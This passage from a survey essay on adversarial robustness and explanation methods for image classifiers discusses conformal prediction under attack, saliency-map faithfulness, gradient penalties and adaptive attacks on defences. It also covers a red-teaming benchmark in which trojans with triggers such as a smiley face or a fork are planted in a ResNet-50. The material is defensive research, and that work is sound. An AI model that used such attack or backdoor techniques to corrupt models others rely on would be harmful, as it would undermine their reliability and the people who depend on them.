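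An attack breaks exchangeability because it changes the new inputs but not the 99 examples. If the animal is a wolf and the attacker lowers the probability of wolf from 0.32 to 0.25, the true answer drops out of the set. Such changes over many inputs can push coverage far below 90%. An attacker can also aim to enlarge the sets until they are useless, as *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes.

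One response is to attack the calibration examples too. Qian and Xing show that coverage rises with the strength of this calibration attack, and that a suitable strength can keep coverage between, say, 87% and 93% over a range of real attacks. The defender still has to guess the range of attacks.

Smoothing offers a firmer guarantee. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) sets out a method by Gendler and colleagues that replaces the score S with

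S̃(x, y) = Φ⁻¹(average of S(x + noise, y) over Gaussian noise).

Smoothing treats every input the same way, so it preserves exchangeability among unattacked inputs, as *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) notes. Averaging over noise with standard deviation σ also limits the attacker, because a change of Euclidean length ε can raise S̃ by at most ε/σ. The defender therefore adds ε/σ to the threshold, so that any true answer that would have been in the set before the attack stays in it.

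In the example, suppose the average scores over noisy copies equal the original ones. The defender first converts the threshold of 0.7 to Φ⁻¹(0.7) ≈ 0.52. With ε = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, the defender then adds ε/σ = 0.5, and applying Φ to the sum gives a new threshold of about 0.85. The set now includes every answer with an average probability of at least 0.15, so it contains "fox" as well as "dog" and "wolf".

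This guarantee is weaker than the original because it covers only changes up to ε, and it makes the sets larger even when nobody attacks. The average over noise is also estimated from a limited number of copies. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports that a corrected version of the method often produces trivial sets, and uses neural network verifiers instead of smoothing. Newer methods try to reduce the computation that smoothing requires. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) tested one on CIFAR-10, where its sets withstood attacks that broke the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction.

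### Why the sets grow

In *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) found that adversarial training shrinks conformal sets when an attacker is present, which agrees with Qian and Xing's results. An ordinary network's sets contained an average of 1.03 classes on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, but nearly all ten classes under attacks of up to 8/255 per pixel. An adversarially trained network's sets averaged 2.54 classes under attack, which is smaller than the ordinary network's sets under attack but larger than its sets on unaltered images.

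Without an attacker, we would still expect an adversarially trained network to produce larger sets, for two reasons. First, it is less accurate. A network that is right on 95% of images can reach 90% coverage with a single answer per image, but one that is right on 87% has to offer a second answer for some images. Second, adversarial training tends to spread probability more evenly over the classes. This lowers the probability of the right answer, which raises the threshold Q and lets more wrong answers into the set.

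How a network spreads probability across classes matters even after adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, a variant of adversarial training called MART raised accuracy under attack from 24.9% to 27.4%, but its prediction sets grew from 14.3 to 15.3 classes. Liu and colleagues made the sets smaller by penalising evenly spread predictions during training. A developer who wants small sets should therefore measure their size, because better accuracy under attack doesn't guarantee smaller sets.

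### Rare failures and people who look for them

Defenders of worst-case testing can point out that averages hide the failures that matter most. For Qwen3-VL-30B, one of the models Saxena and colleagues tested, the 133 distortions reduced accuracy on visual questions by about 1.7 points on average, but the worst reduced it by 29.4 points. A company whose software resizes images in the wrong way would face the worst case on every image, even though the average loss would reassure most buyers.

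Finding such failures requires searching for the worst change, as in adversarial research, but the search can cover changes that occur in use. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) applies this idea to training. Its method learns a model of how snow or haze alters an image, then trains a classifier to withstand the worst variations. On street signs, these classifiers did better than the baselines under worst-case natural variation.

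Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper with Gilmer, disagrees with part of it in a short section of his own. He argues that for security, the number of errors matters less than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them, and use them against other models. He thinks developers should measure accuracy both with and without an attacker, and weight the two by how often they expect attacks.

Suppose that a share q of images come from attackers and that Mądry and colleagues' ordinary network gets all of those wrong. By their figures, it is then right on 95.2% × (1 − q) of all images, and their adversarially trained network is right on 87.3% × (1 − q) + 45.8% × q. The adversarially trained network is right more often overall only if q is above about 15%. Few systems face that many attacks in normal operation, so on this calculation most developers would choose the ordinary network.

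An error can become more common because attackers repeat what works. An error on one input in a million barely affects average accuracy until somebody finds that input and submits it a thousand times a day. An attacker has no reason to limit changes to 8 brightness levels per pixel, so developers searching for errors should also test cropping, added lines, fog and resizing.

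## Do robust models have truer explanations or only cleaner ones?

The input gradient of an ordinary image classifier usually looks like random noise. If the classifier has been adversarially trained, a viewer can often make out the pictured object in the gradient. Tsipras and colleagues called this an unexpected benefit of robustness. This result and the patterns Engstrom and colleagues found inside robust networks both fit the view that such networks use features people recognise.

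But a map can resemble the object without showing what the network used. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran photographs through an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. The resulting pictures looked strikingly like the maps from some popular explanation methods.

Every gradient map correctly gives the slope of the network's score, but people also assume that brighter pixels mattered more to the prediction, which is open to doubt. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tests that assumption. It is the paper to read first on this question, especially its fifth section, where the researchers know in advance which pixels carry the information.

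### Why the maps look like the object

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, began with a linear classifier whose score is w·x. The shortest change that flips its answer has length

ρ = |w·x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖·|cos θ|,

where θ is the angle between the image x and the gradient w. For a given image, then, the classifier is more robust exactly when its gradient looks more like the image or its negative. The small classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) has an angle of 68 degrees to the input (1, 1, 1) and fails after a change of length 0.65. With weights (1, 1, 1) the angle would be zero and the distance 1.73.

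Deep networks follow this rule only loosely. Etmann and colleagues trained networks with varying penalties on the size of the gradient, a method that also makes networks harder to attack. On ImageNet, the more robust networks had maps that resembled the images more on average. But within a single ImageNet network, the images that were hardest to attack did not have better-aligned maps. The theory therefore explains a trend across networks but not why any particular map looks as it does.

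Alignment is also a poor measure of faithfulness, since a map that copied the photograph would align perfectly with it whatever the network did. Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability. A digit classifier may rely on the absence of a stroke, but the background pixels where the stroke would be are zero, so they add nothing to w·x.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju offer a more general explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023). Natural photographs occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. A step along the surface leads to another plausible photograph, while a step off it adds something like static. They proved that, for very small random noise, the share of a model's response caused by the off-surface part of the noise equals the off-surface share of its gradient's squared length. If a model hardly reacts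 to static, its gradient must therefore lie almost along the surface, which makes the gradient look like a difference between natural images.

An example with two features, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal in real data shows how training can bring this about. The models x₁, 10x₁ − 9x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 give the same score to every real person. The share of the gradient's squared length that points away from the real data is 50% for the first model, 99.7% for the second and zero for the third. A penalty on the gradient's squared length selects the third model, because it has the shortest gradient of any linear model that gives these scores.

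Robustness improves gradient maps only up to a point. Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods at increasing strength and found three regimes. Weakly robust networks were accurate but reacted more to static than to changes along the surface, and their gradients looked noisy. Moderately robust networks ignored static, stayed accurate and had the best-looking gradients. Excessively robust networks also stopped reacting to differences between real images, so their accuracy and gradient maps got worse.

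Srinivas and colleagues scored the maps by comparing them with the output of a diffusion model, an image generator that estimates which changes would make a picture more typical. The score measures how natural a map looks, but not whether the classifier used the highlighted pixels.

### Why attacks on every pixel make maps sparse

Maps from adversarially trained networks also tend to be sparse, with a few bright pixels on a dark background. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, trace this to the threat model. Under small changes, a network behaves much like a linear classifier whose weights are its input gradient g, so an attacker who may change each pixel by ε can move the score by about

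ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁.

Training against this attacker therefore penalises the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. An attacker with a limit on Euclidean length instead moves the score by ε‖g‖₂, so training penalises the gradient's Euclidean length. In each case, the norm in the penalty is the dual of the norm that limits the attack.

The two penalties favour different models. Suppose that two classes differ by 1 in one feature and by 0.8 in another, and that a linear model's scores for them must differ by 1. Weights of (1, 0) and weights of about (0.61, 0.49) both achieve this. The sums of their absolute values are 1 and 1.10, so training against per-pixel attacks favours the first model, which ignores the weaker feature. Their Euclidean lengths are 1 and 0.78, so training against Euclidean attacks favours the second, which uses both features.

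Lunk and colleagues proved a version of this for two-class classifiers with one hidden layer of ReLUs. As the number of examples and neurons grows without limit, and ε and the weight decay shrink at matched rates, the trained networks approach a classifier that, among the most accurate ones possible, minimises a combination of average ‖g‖₁ and a measure of complexity. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, and its training objective matches standard adversarial training only for certain loss functions.

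Their experiments suggest that the result extends to ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where training against stronger per-pixel attacks gave gradients with smaller sums and more near-zero entries. Neither weight decay nor training against Euclidean attacks increased sparsity, which is good evidence that the dual norm is responsible.

The theorem describes a change in the network itself. In the example with two features, the second feature no longer affects the score, so a map that leaves it out is correct. But the theorem also favours classifiers whose gradient is zero at many inputs, away from the boundary between classes. A blank map there correctly shows that tiny changes have no effect, but not which parts of the photograph led to the answer.

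### Sparser maps, but more stable ones?

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) measures the sparsity, stability and faithfulness of saliency maps separately. The Gini index measures sparsity, and is near 0 if all pixels have equal importance and near 1 if a few pixels have nearly all of it. Relative output stability compares the change in a map with the change in the network's outputs, and lower values are better. The faithfulness test, ROAD, removes the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how much accuracy falls, so higher scores are better. The results for CIFAR-10 are below.

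| Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no attack | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, attacked | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| Sparsity of the gradient | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Relative output stability of the gradient (lower is better) | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Faithfulness of the gradient | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Faithfulness of integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

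Adversarial training made the maps much sparser but worsened their stability when measured relative to the change in the network's output. When Bhusal and colleagues directly compared the maps before and after adding noise to the images, adversarial training improved stability. Both results can be right because the same noise changes a robust network's output less. Dividing the map's change by that smaller output change can give a worse score even if the map changes no more than before.

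In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object to tests that largely ignore changes in the model's output, because such tests can make a weakness of the network look like a flaw in the explanation method. A claim that explanations are "more stable" is therefore incomplete without the comparison behind it.

The smoothing in the last column blurs activations inside the network. After the first block of layers, a filter averages neighbouring activations, and the network adds a learned mixture of the result back to the original. This barely changed the gradient's stability on CIFAR-10. It helped more on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, where adversarial training had worsened the score from 11.03 to 13.12 and smoothing brought it back to 11.77. In the paper's main results, smoothing beat plain adversarial training in all six comparisons but never quite matched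 the ordinary network's score. One of the six is uncertain because the paper gives both 4.36 and 4.16 for the same network and method. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, however, mean and median filters did better than the ordinary network.

The gain in sparsity also depends on the data. On ImageNette, sparsity rose only from 0.51 to 0.53, while accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8%.

Bhusal and colleagues then showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated from 1 to 5 whether each map gave them enough information to understand the decision. The average ratings were 2.08 for ordinary networks, 2.99 for adversarially trained ones and 3.33 with smoothing. Ratings for trust in the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, respectively. In a side-by-side comparison, 58% found the smoothed network's map easiest to understand, 27% chose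 the adversarially trained network's and 15% chose the ordinary one's.

These ratings show that people like the maps, but nobody asked the students to predict what a network would do or to find a fault in it. The students also put more trust in networks that make about twice as many mistakes on unaltered images. In the wolf and husky experiment, by contrast, the explanations were useful because they made people trust a bad classifier less.

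### Three ways to test faithfulness

The easiest test of an explanation method is to randomize a trained network's weights and check whether the explanation map changes. Adebayo and colleagues did this layer by layer, from the output down. The input gradient changed, and so did Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to highlight regions. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map even when the weights were random. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the signs of the scores no longer matched the original map. The outline remained because integrated gradients multiplies by the input image.

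Their other check is to retrain the network on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorised them. If the map for a CT scan stayed the same after retraining on shuffled diagnoses, it could not be explaining the link between scan and diagnosis.

A method that fails these checks is unsuitable for debugging, but passing them only shows that the map depends on the network in some way. Whether a method fails may depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation also passed on these. The randomisation checks compare explanation methods on one network, and the gradient generally passes, so the checks can't show whether a robust network's gradient is more faithful than an ordinary network's.

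Removing pixels tests a map more directly. If the highest-ranked pixels mattered, the network's confidence should fall when they are removed. But something has to replace them, and if they are replaced with black squares, the image no longer resembles the training data, so confidence may fall for that reason instead.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much this choice matters for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed patches in the order given by each map and averaged the network's confidence over the whole process. A lower average means that confidence fell faster. Like Grad-CAM, gradient attention rollout and HiResCAM use gradients.

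| What replaces the patches | Random order | Gradient attention rollout | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| Lowest intensity in the scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Nothing, since the network ignores the patch | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the top two methods hardly beat a random order, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. When the network ignored the removed patches instead, all three methods clearly beat the random order. The top two methods swap places between rows, but their confidence intervals overlap, so the swap may be due to chance. The more reliable finding is that one choice of replacement can hide nearly all the difference between a useful map and a random one. The study used only 116 test scans and a classifier that was right 57% of the time,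 though a map can be faithful to a mediocre classifier.

The random column is also important for comparing networks, because adversarially trained networks may cope better or worse with missing pixels however the pixels are ranked. Bhusal and colleagues' rise from 0.20 to 0.23 would mean more if each score were reported alongside that of a random ranking on the same network.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the remaining test, ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, then trains a new network on the altered images so that the test images resemble those it was trained on. It compares this network's accuracy with the result of deleting pixels at random. According to Shah and colleagues, several explanation methods, including the plain gradient, did no better than random.

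*GANMEX* (2020) notes, however, that deletion tests a particular network, while retraining indicates whether the map found the dataset's key features. Suppose two pixels always carry the same information and a network uses only the first. A faithful map marks the first, and deleting that pixel ruins the network's answer. But a network retrained without that pixel would use the second and lose no accuracy, so the same map would fail the retraining test. A map that marked both pixels would pass, even though the original network ignores the second.

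Blurring can also improve the result. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that smoothing one method's maps brought its retraining result level with those of two smoother methods, although smoothing adds no information about the network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias of this kind in both ROAR and ROAD. Bhusal and colleagues used ROAD, and their largest gain in the gradient's faithfulness, from 0.13 to 0.19 on ImageNette, came when they added smoothing. Some of that gain may come from the test's bias toward blurry maps.

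### When researchers know which pixels matter

Shah and colleagues first improved the retraining test. They trained one new network on only the top-ranked pixels of each image and another on only the bottom-ranked pixels, then subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. A positive difference means that the top-ranked pixels carry more information than the bottom-ranked ones.

For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative when each network was given less than 40% of the pixels. This means the brightest pixels were less informative than the darkest, so the maps were worse than a random ranking. For adversarially trained networks, the difference was positive and grew as the training attacks got stronger. Ordinary gradients did pass the test for a simple network trained on house numbers. However, the test measures how informative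 the pixels are, not whether the network uses them.

Their other experiment mostly avoids that problem. Each image in their BlockMNIST dataset has a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top or bottom half, chosen at random, and a square pattern in the other half. The pattern is the same for both classes. All the networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their answers, so the researchers knew the networks relied on the digit.

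The ordinary networks' gradients nevertheless highlighted both halves, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted the digit but not the pattern. When Shah and colleagues always put the digit in the top half, the ordinary networks' maps became correct too. They conclude that an ordinary network's gradient marks places where the evidence could have been in other images, and they call this feature leakage.

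A smaller example shows how robustness can stop the leakage. Suppose that one of five numbers is +1 or −1, which gives the label, and the other four are zero. An ordinary classifier can add up all five. It is always right, but its gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) no matter which number gives the label. If an attacker can change each number by up to 0.35, the score for a positive case can fall from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, which flips the answer. A robust classifier can ignore any number between −0.35 and 0.35 and add up only the excess. For (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) its score is 0.65, the worst attack lowers it to 0.30, and the gradient is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). To resist the attack, the classifier has to ignore small changes to the zeros, which also removes their positions from the gradient map.

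Shah and colleagues found this pattern in trained networks on almost the same data. The ordinary network gave equal weight to all five places, while the network trained against changes of 0.35 highlighted only the place with the evidence. They also proved that this equal weighting can arise in an infinitely wide ordinary network.

The ordinary gradient is accurate in these cases, because drawing part of a digit in the empty half would change the network's score. But someone who asks why the network answered "1" wants to know what it used in this image, and the robust network's gradient comes much closer to showing that. So on BlockMNIST, the robust maps are truer in the sense that most readers care about.

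Srinivas and colleagues ran a related test in which the letter A appeared beside each digit as a distraction. Both an ordinary and a robust network reacted less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the gap was much larger for the robust one. They also point out that if every part of an image helps to predict the class, even the best possible classifier's gradient would cover the whole image rather than show one object clearly.

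### Tables and text

Robust patterns in photographs are often ones that people recognise. Cresswell argues that this doesn't hold for other kinds of data, where adversarial training can make explanations less faithful. His argument is plausible, but the papers he cites on text and audio demonstrate attacks and don't measure explanations.

The sparsity theorem isn't specific to images, so it should also apply to a table of continuous measurements such as incomes and debts. A loan model trained against changes of ε in every column should rely on fewer columns, which might make its decisions easier to explain. But which columns it keeps can depend on their units. In the example of two features that differ by 1 and 0.8 between the classes, measuring the second in units half as large turns 0.8 into 1.6, and training then drops the first feature instead. Unlike pixels, income and age don't share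 a natural scale, so a bank could change the explanation for its model's decisions by changing how it scales the data.

There is little evidence on tabular data, and it is less encouraging than the evidence on images. Senthilkumar found that adversarial training made counterfactual explanations clearly more plausible for images of digits but only partly so for house-price data, and a plausible explanation may not be faithful to the model. The theorem applies poorly to text because its proof assumes that data vary continuously, and a word can't change by a small ε. Attacks on word embeddings, the numbers that represent words inside a model, would fit the theorem better, but people can't read embeddings the way they read a saliency map.

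### An experiment that could separate true from clean

There is strong evidence that adversarial training makes gradient maps for images look better, and a convincing explanation of why the maps are sparse. The maps become more stable under noise, though they can become less stable relative to the output. The evidence on faithfulness favours robust networks too, but the best of it comes from tests on small artificial images, where the digit is both what the network used and what a person would expect it to use. A map that highlighted familiar objects for some other reason would also have passed these tests.

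*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) points out that methods that keep the shape of an explanation map stable under attack don't guarantee that the model uses the right features. The paper proposes training the model so that its explanations match a target, but the model might learn to produce the target map while still relying on other features.

A better test would make the network rely on something that looks wrong. Researchers could put a dog or a cat in each photograph and a striped or dotted patch in a random corner, then train some networks to name the animal and others to name the pattern. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used a similar design to compare explanation methods. The new experiment would add adversarial training at several strengths. Swapping animals and patches in the test images would confirm what each network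 used.

If robust models have truer maps, the maps from networks trained on patterns should highlight the patch and not the dog. If the maps are only cleaner, the dog should still appear. A third set of photographs, with a faint texture as a non-robust feature, would show whether the maps also reveal features that people cannot see. Adversarial training makes networks rely much less on such textures, so the researchers would have to measure how much a network still relies on the texture before faulting its map for leaving it out.

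## Does understanding a model help to defend it?

Adversarial training often gives an image classifier clearer gradient maps. Conversely, defenders would like understanding a model to help protect it. People mean different things by this, and each claim needs its own evidence: training a model to have readable explanations might make it harder to attack, explanations might reveal faults before anyone uses the model, and reading its internal activity might catch failures during use.

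### A penalty on the input gradient

Some explanation methods smooth a noisy gradient before showing it to anyone. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, objected that this can hide a real weakness, because attackers use the raw gradient. They proposed smoothing the network instead, with a penalty added to the usual loss:

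minimise over θ the average of L(θ, x, y) + λ‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖₂².

The second term is large when a small change to the input would change the loss a lot, and λ sets the term's weight. The technique dates from 1992. In the paper's experiments, it slightly more than doubled training time, while adversarial training with a single-step attack nearly tripled it.

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small networks on three image datasets of digits and letters. They made adversarial examples against each network and tried them on all the others. When the changes to the images were large, the penalised networks generally resisted other networks' adversarial examples best, and their gradients looked smoother and easier to interpret. But the penalised networks seemed "vulnerable to white-box attacks".

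Some of those white-box successes may not have been real errors. If an altered 0 looks like a 6, labelling it a 6 is correct. In a pilot study, 11 participants agreed with the attacker's chosen label for 16.4% of the altered digits made against a penalised network, compared with 2.0% of those made against an ordinary one. The difference was smaller for photographs of house numbers, where they agreed with 46.3% and 40.0% of the labels.

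A small loss gradient doesn't guarantee robustness. The small classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) gives the input (1, 1, 1) a score of 1.5, and the squared length of its loss gradient there is 0.175. Multiplying all the weights by 4 raises the score to 6 and the confidence to 0.998. The squared length falls to 0.0005, about 340 times smaller, yet an attacker still flips the answer by changing each feature by 0.43. (On inputs that the classifier gets wrong, larger weights make the gradient longer, so the penalty doesn't simply reward large weights.)

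Ross and Doshi-Velez saw an extreme case in defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier one. On two of the three datasets, the distilled network's gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, so the single-step attack left the images unchanged. The network looked robust, but adversarial examples made against other networks fooled it at least as easily as they fooled an undefended network.

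### Why success against fixed attacks is weak evidence

A fixed attack is one that existed before the defence and is run with its standard settings. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that such an attack may fail because it doesn't suit the new defence, even if just as many adversarial examples exist as before. An adaptive attacker looks for an attack that still works against that defence.

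*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends running many attacks and counting an image as safe only if all of them fail on it. Suppose one attack fools a network on half the images and another fools it on the other half. Reporting the attacks separately would show 50% accuracy under each, even though an attacker who tries both can fool the network on every image.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, although the papers proposing them included attempts at adaptive evaluation. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Their paper is the one to read first on how to test a defence, because it explains how they arrived at each attack.

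The gradient penalty has held up better than its first results suggested. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) tested it with attacks that don't use gradients, so a network couldn't appear robust merely because its gradients were useless to an attacker. Adversarial training was still about five percentage points more robust, but took more than twice as long.

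In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) then tried the penalty on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. They tested the model with AutoAttack, a standard set of white-box and black-box attacks. The table shows its accuracy for different limits on how much an attack can change each pixel.

| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
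|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalised network was trained without adversarial examples, and each training step took 63% as long as a step of adversarial training. AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, so an attack designed around the penalty might fool the network more often. But Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran a published list of sanity checks, such as checking that accuracy falls to zero when the attacker may make very large changes.

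They think earlier attempts did worse because of ReLUs. When they applied the penalty to ResNet-50, which uses ReLUs, its ordinary accuracy fell sharply and its robustness barely improved. When they replaced the ReLUs with smooth functions, the same penalty nearly matched adversarial training. A ReLU network's slope can change abruptly, so a gentle slope at a training image may give little protection a short distance away.

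### Is it the readability that protects?

The ImageNet result is good evidence that small gradients make a network robust, but weaker evidence that readable explanations do. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues penalised the sum of the gradient's absolute values, much as training against per-pixel attacks does. This penalty does not measure readability, so the more readable maps may be a by-product.

Researchers tested readability more directly by training a network to concentrate its gradient on the edges in each image, without penalising the gradient's size. This made the network considerably more robust. It is the best evidence that readable gradients improve robustness, although the training might have helped by indirectly shrinking the gradient. The result also covers only one simple visual pattern. Earlier work that aligned gradients with typical images of each class had improved robustness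 on small datasets, but only slightly on a harder one.

Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, use explanations themselves to decide what a network should ignore. Their method repeats the following steps.

1. Run LIME on the training images to score their parts.
2. Flag parts that have a high score, a steep gradient, or a score that varies a lot when the image changes slightly. For the first two, compare the network with a reference network, a ResNet-50, to judge whether the part is relevant to the class.
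3. Mask the flagged parts and penalise the network's gradient on them.
4. Retrain the network, adding adversarial examples from the single-step attack.

On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, a method that uses LIME to refine a network raised accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks from 44.06% to 71.41%. However, the method also includes adversarial training, and the reported accuracies compare the refined network only with the baseline, so they don't show how much LIME contributed. If the reference network was trained in the ordinary way, it may also rely on the same non-robust features as the network it is supposed to correct.

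Wang and colleagues' tests on foggy images show how much the choice of attack matters.

| Largest change per pixel | Baseline, single-step | Refined, single-step | Baseline, projected gradient descent | Refined, projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 28.49% | 57.69% | 4.98% | 34.31% |
| 0.02 | 10.64% | 57.08% | 0.09% | 7.42% |
| 0.03 | 6.84% | 57.48% | 0.00% | 2.01% |

Tripling the permitted change hardly affected the refined network's accuracy under the single-step attack, which is a warning sign, because a larger change should help an attacker. Projected gradient descent found the errors that the single step had missed. Under the strongest version of that attack, the refined network kept between 53% and 72% accuracy on eleven kinds of image damage and did worst on the twelfth, fog. Nobody has published an adaptive attack on this defence, so these figures too are upper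 limits.

Under projected gradient descent with changes of up to 0.01, the refined network averaged 84.81% accuracy on damaged images, well above its 71.41% on undamaged ones. This is hard to explain, because damage should make images harder to classify. Perhaps the networks in the two tests were trained differently.

Wang and colleagues also derive a minimum distance that an attacker must move the input. Their formula leaves out the gradient on flagged parts of the input, on the grounds that training has made it small. But many small gradients can add up, as they do in a linear classifier with many inputs. If 1,000 flagged values each have a gradient of 0.01, an attacker who changes all of them by ε can move the score by 10ε, and the formula leaves out this change. The true minimum may therefore be much shorter than the formula gives.

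*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* adds two penalties to adversarial training. One is for differences between the Grad-CAM maps of an image and its attacked copy, and the other is for maps that stray from a reference mask of the relevant region. Removing any part of the objective worsened either robustness or the explanations. This suggests that the explanation penalties contribute, but the method requires someone to supply the masks.

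### Finding shortcuts before use

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts a dataset's labels for a reason unrelated to the task. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an image classifier that recognised horses well on its test set. Attribution maps highlighted a corner of the photograph, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when they removed the tag, and it classified a picture of a car as a horse when they pasted the tag onto it.

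The edits strengthen this evidence because attribution maps can mislead. A highlighted corner only suggests that the model relies on the tag, but if the answer changes when the tag is changed, that confirms it. To avoid inspecting thousands of maps by eye, Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped similar maps automatically, so that an unusual strategy would appear as a separate cluster.

Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier had a similar fault, since it used snow in the background to identify wolves, but they had planted that clue, whereas nobody had planted the source tag. Both clues were in images the researchers already had. An attribution map can't highlight something that appears in none of the available images, and many failures after deployment involve such things.

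### Adversarial patches as explanations

Researchers can also generate inputs that reveal a model's weaknesses. A feature-level adversarial example is a change that people can see and perhaps describe, so it explains more than an ordinary adversarial example, which usually looks like static. Researchers start with an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. They adjust those numbers, or activations inside the generator, until the resulting patch makes the classifier give a chosen wrong answer. They also require the patch to work after changes such as rotation or a shift in colour, which rules out fragile patterns of pixels.

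If a patch that makes the model output "cicada" looks like a fork, a person can guess that forks cause the error. The guess may be wrong, because the patch might work through some detail that the person hasn't noticed. The person can test the guess by pasting a photograph of a real fork into other images.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, automated this last step. Their program searches a collection of natural pictures for the ones that produce activations in the classifier most similar to those produced by the generated patches. It then keeps the pictures that fool the classifier best. The resulting combinations of ordinary images cause errors and are far easier to describe than generated patterns.

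### A benchmark of planted trojans

Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans, another name for backdoors, in a ResNet-50 to test whether such tools help people. They know each trigger, so they can check whether an explanation is right. Section 5 of their paper is the best introduction to testing explanations this way.

| Type, with four trojans of each | Example | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
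| A small picture pasted into the image | A smiley face makes the answer "bullfrog" | 92.0–98.0% |
| A visual style applied to the whole image | The texture of elephant skin makes the answer "ice cream" | 82.0–100% |
| An object that is naturally in the scene | A fork makes the answer "cicada" | 30.8–42.8% |

Sixteen attribution methods were first tested on images that already contained a pasted trigger. This made the test easier than real use, since someone looking for an unknown fault wouldn't have those images. A good attribution map should have highlighted the trigger, but most methods struggled to do better than a simple edge detector.

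They then tested nine methods that generate images, seven from earlier work and two of their own. For each method, one hundred people looked at its pictures and tried to pick each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With every method, people picked the right trigger at most half the time. The methods based on feature-level adversarial examples were among the best, along with one that generates images to activate the output for the target class. No method worked on the four style trojans. People did best on average when they saw the pictures from all nine methods together, but the advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

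These results support a modest version of the claim. Generated images helped people find faults that a normal test set would miss, but a developer who relied on the images would still miss many faults. Casper and colleagues point out that real faults may be harder to find than trojans, because planting a trojan creates an unusually strong link between trigger and answer. A person looking for a real fault also wouldn't have a list of eight candidates to choose from.

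### Audits of language models

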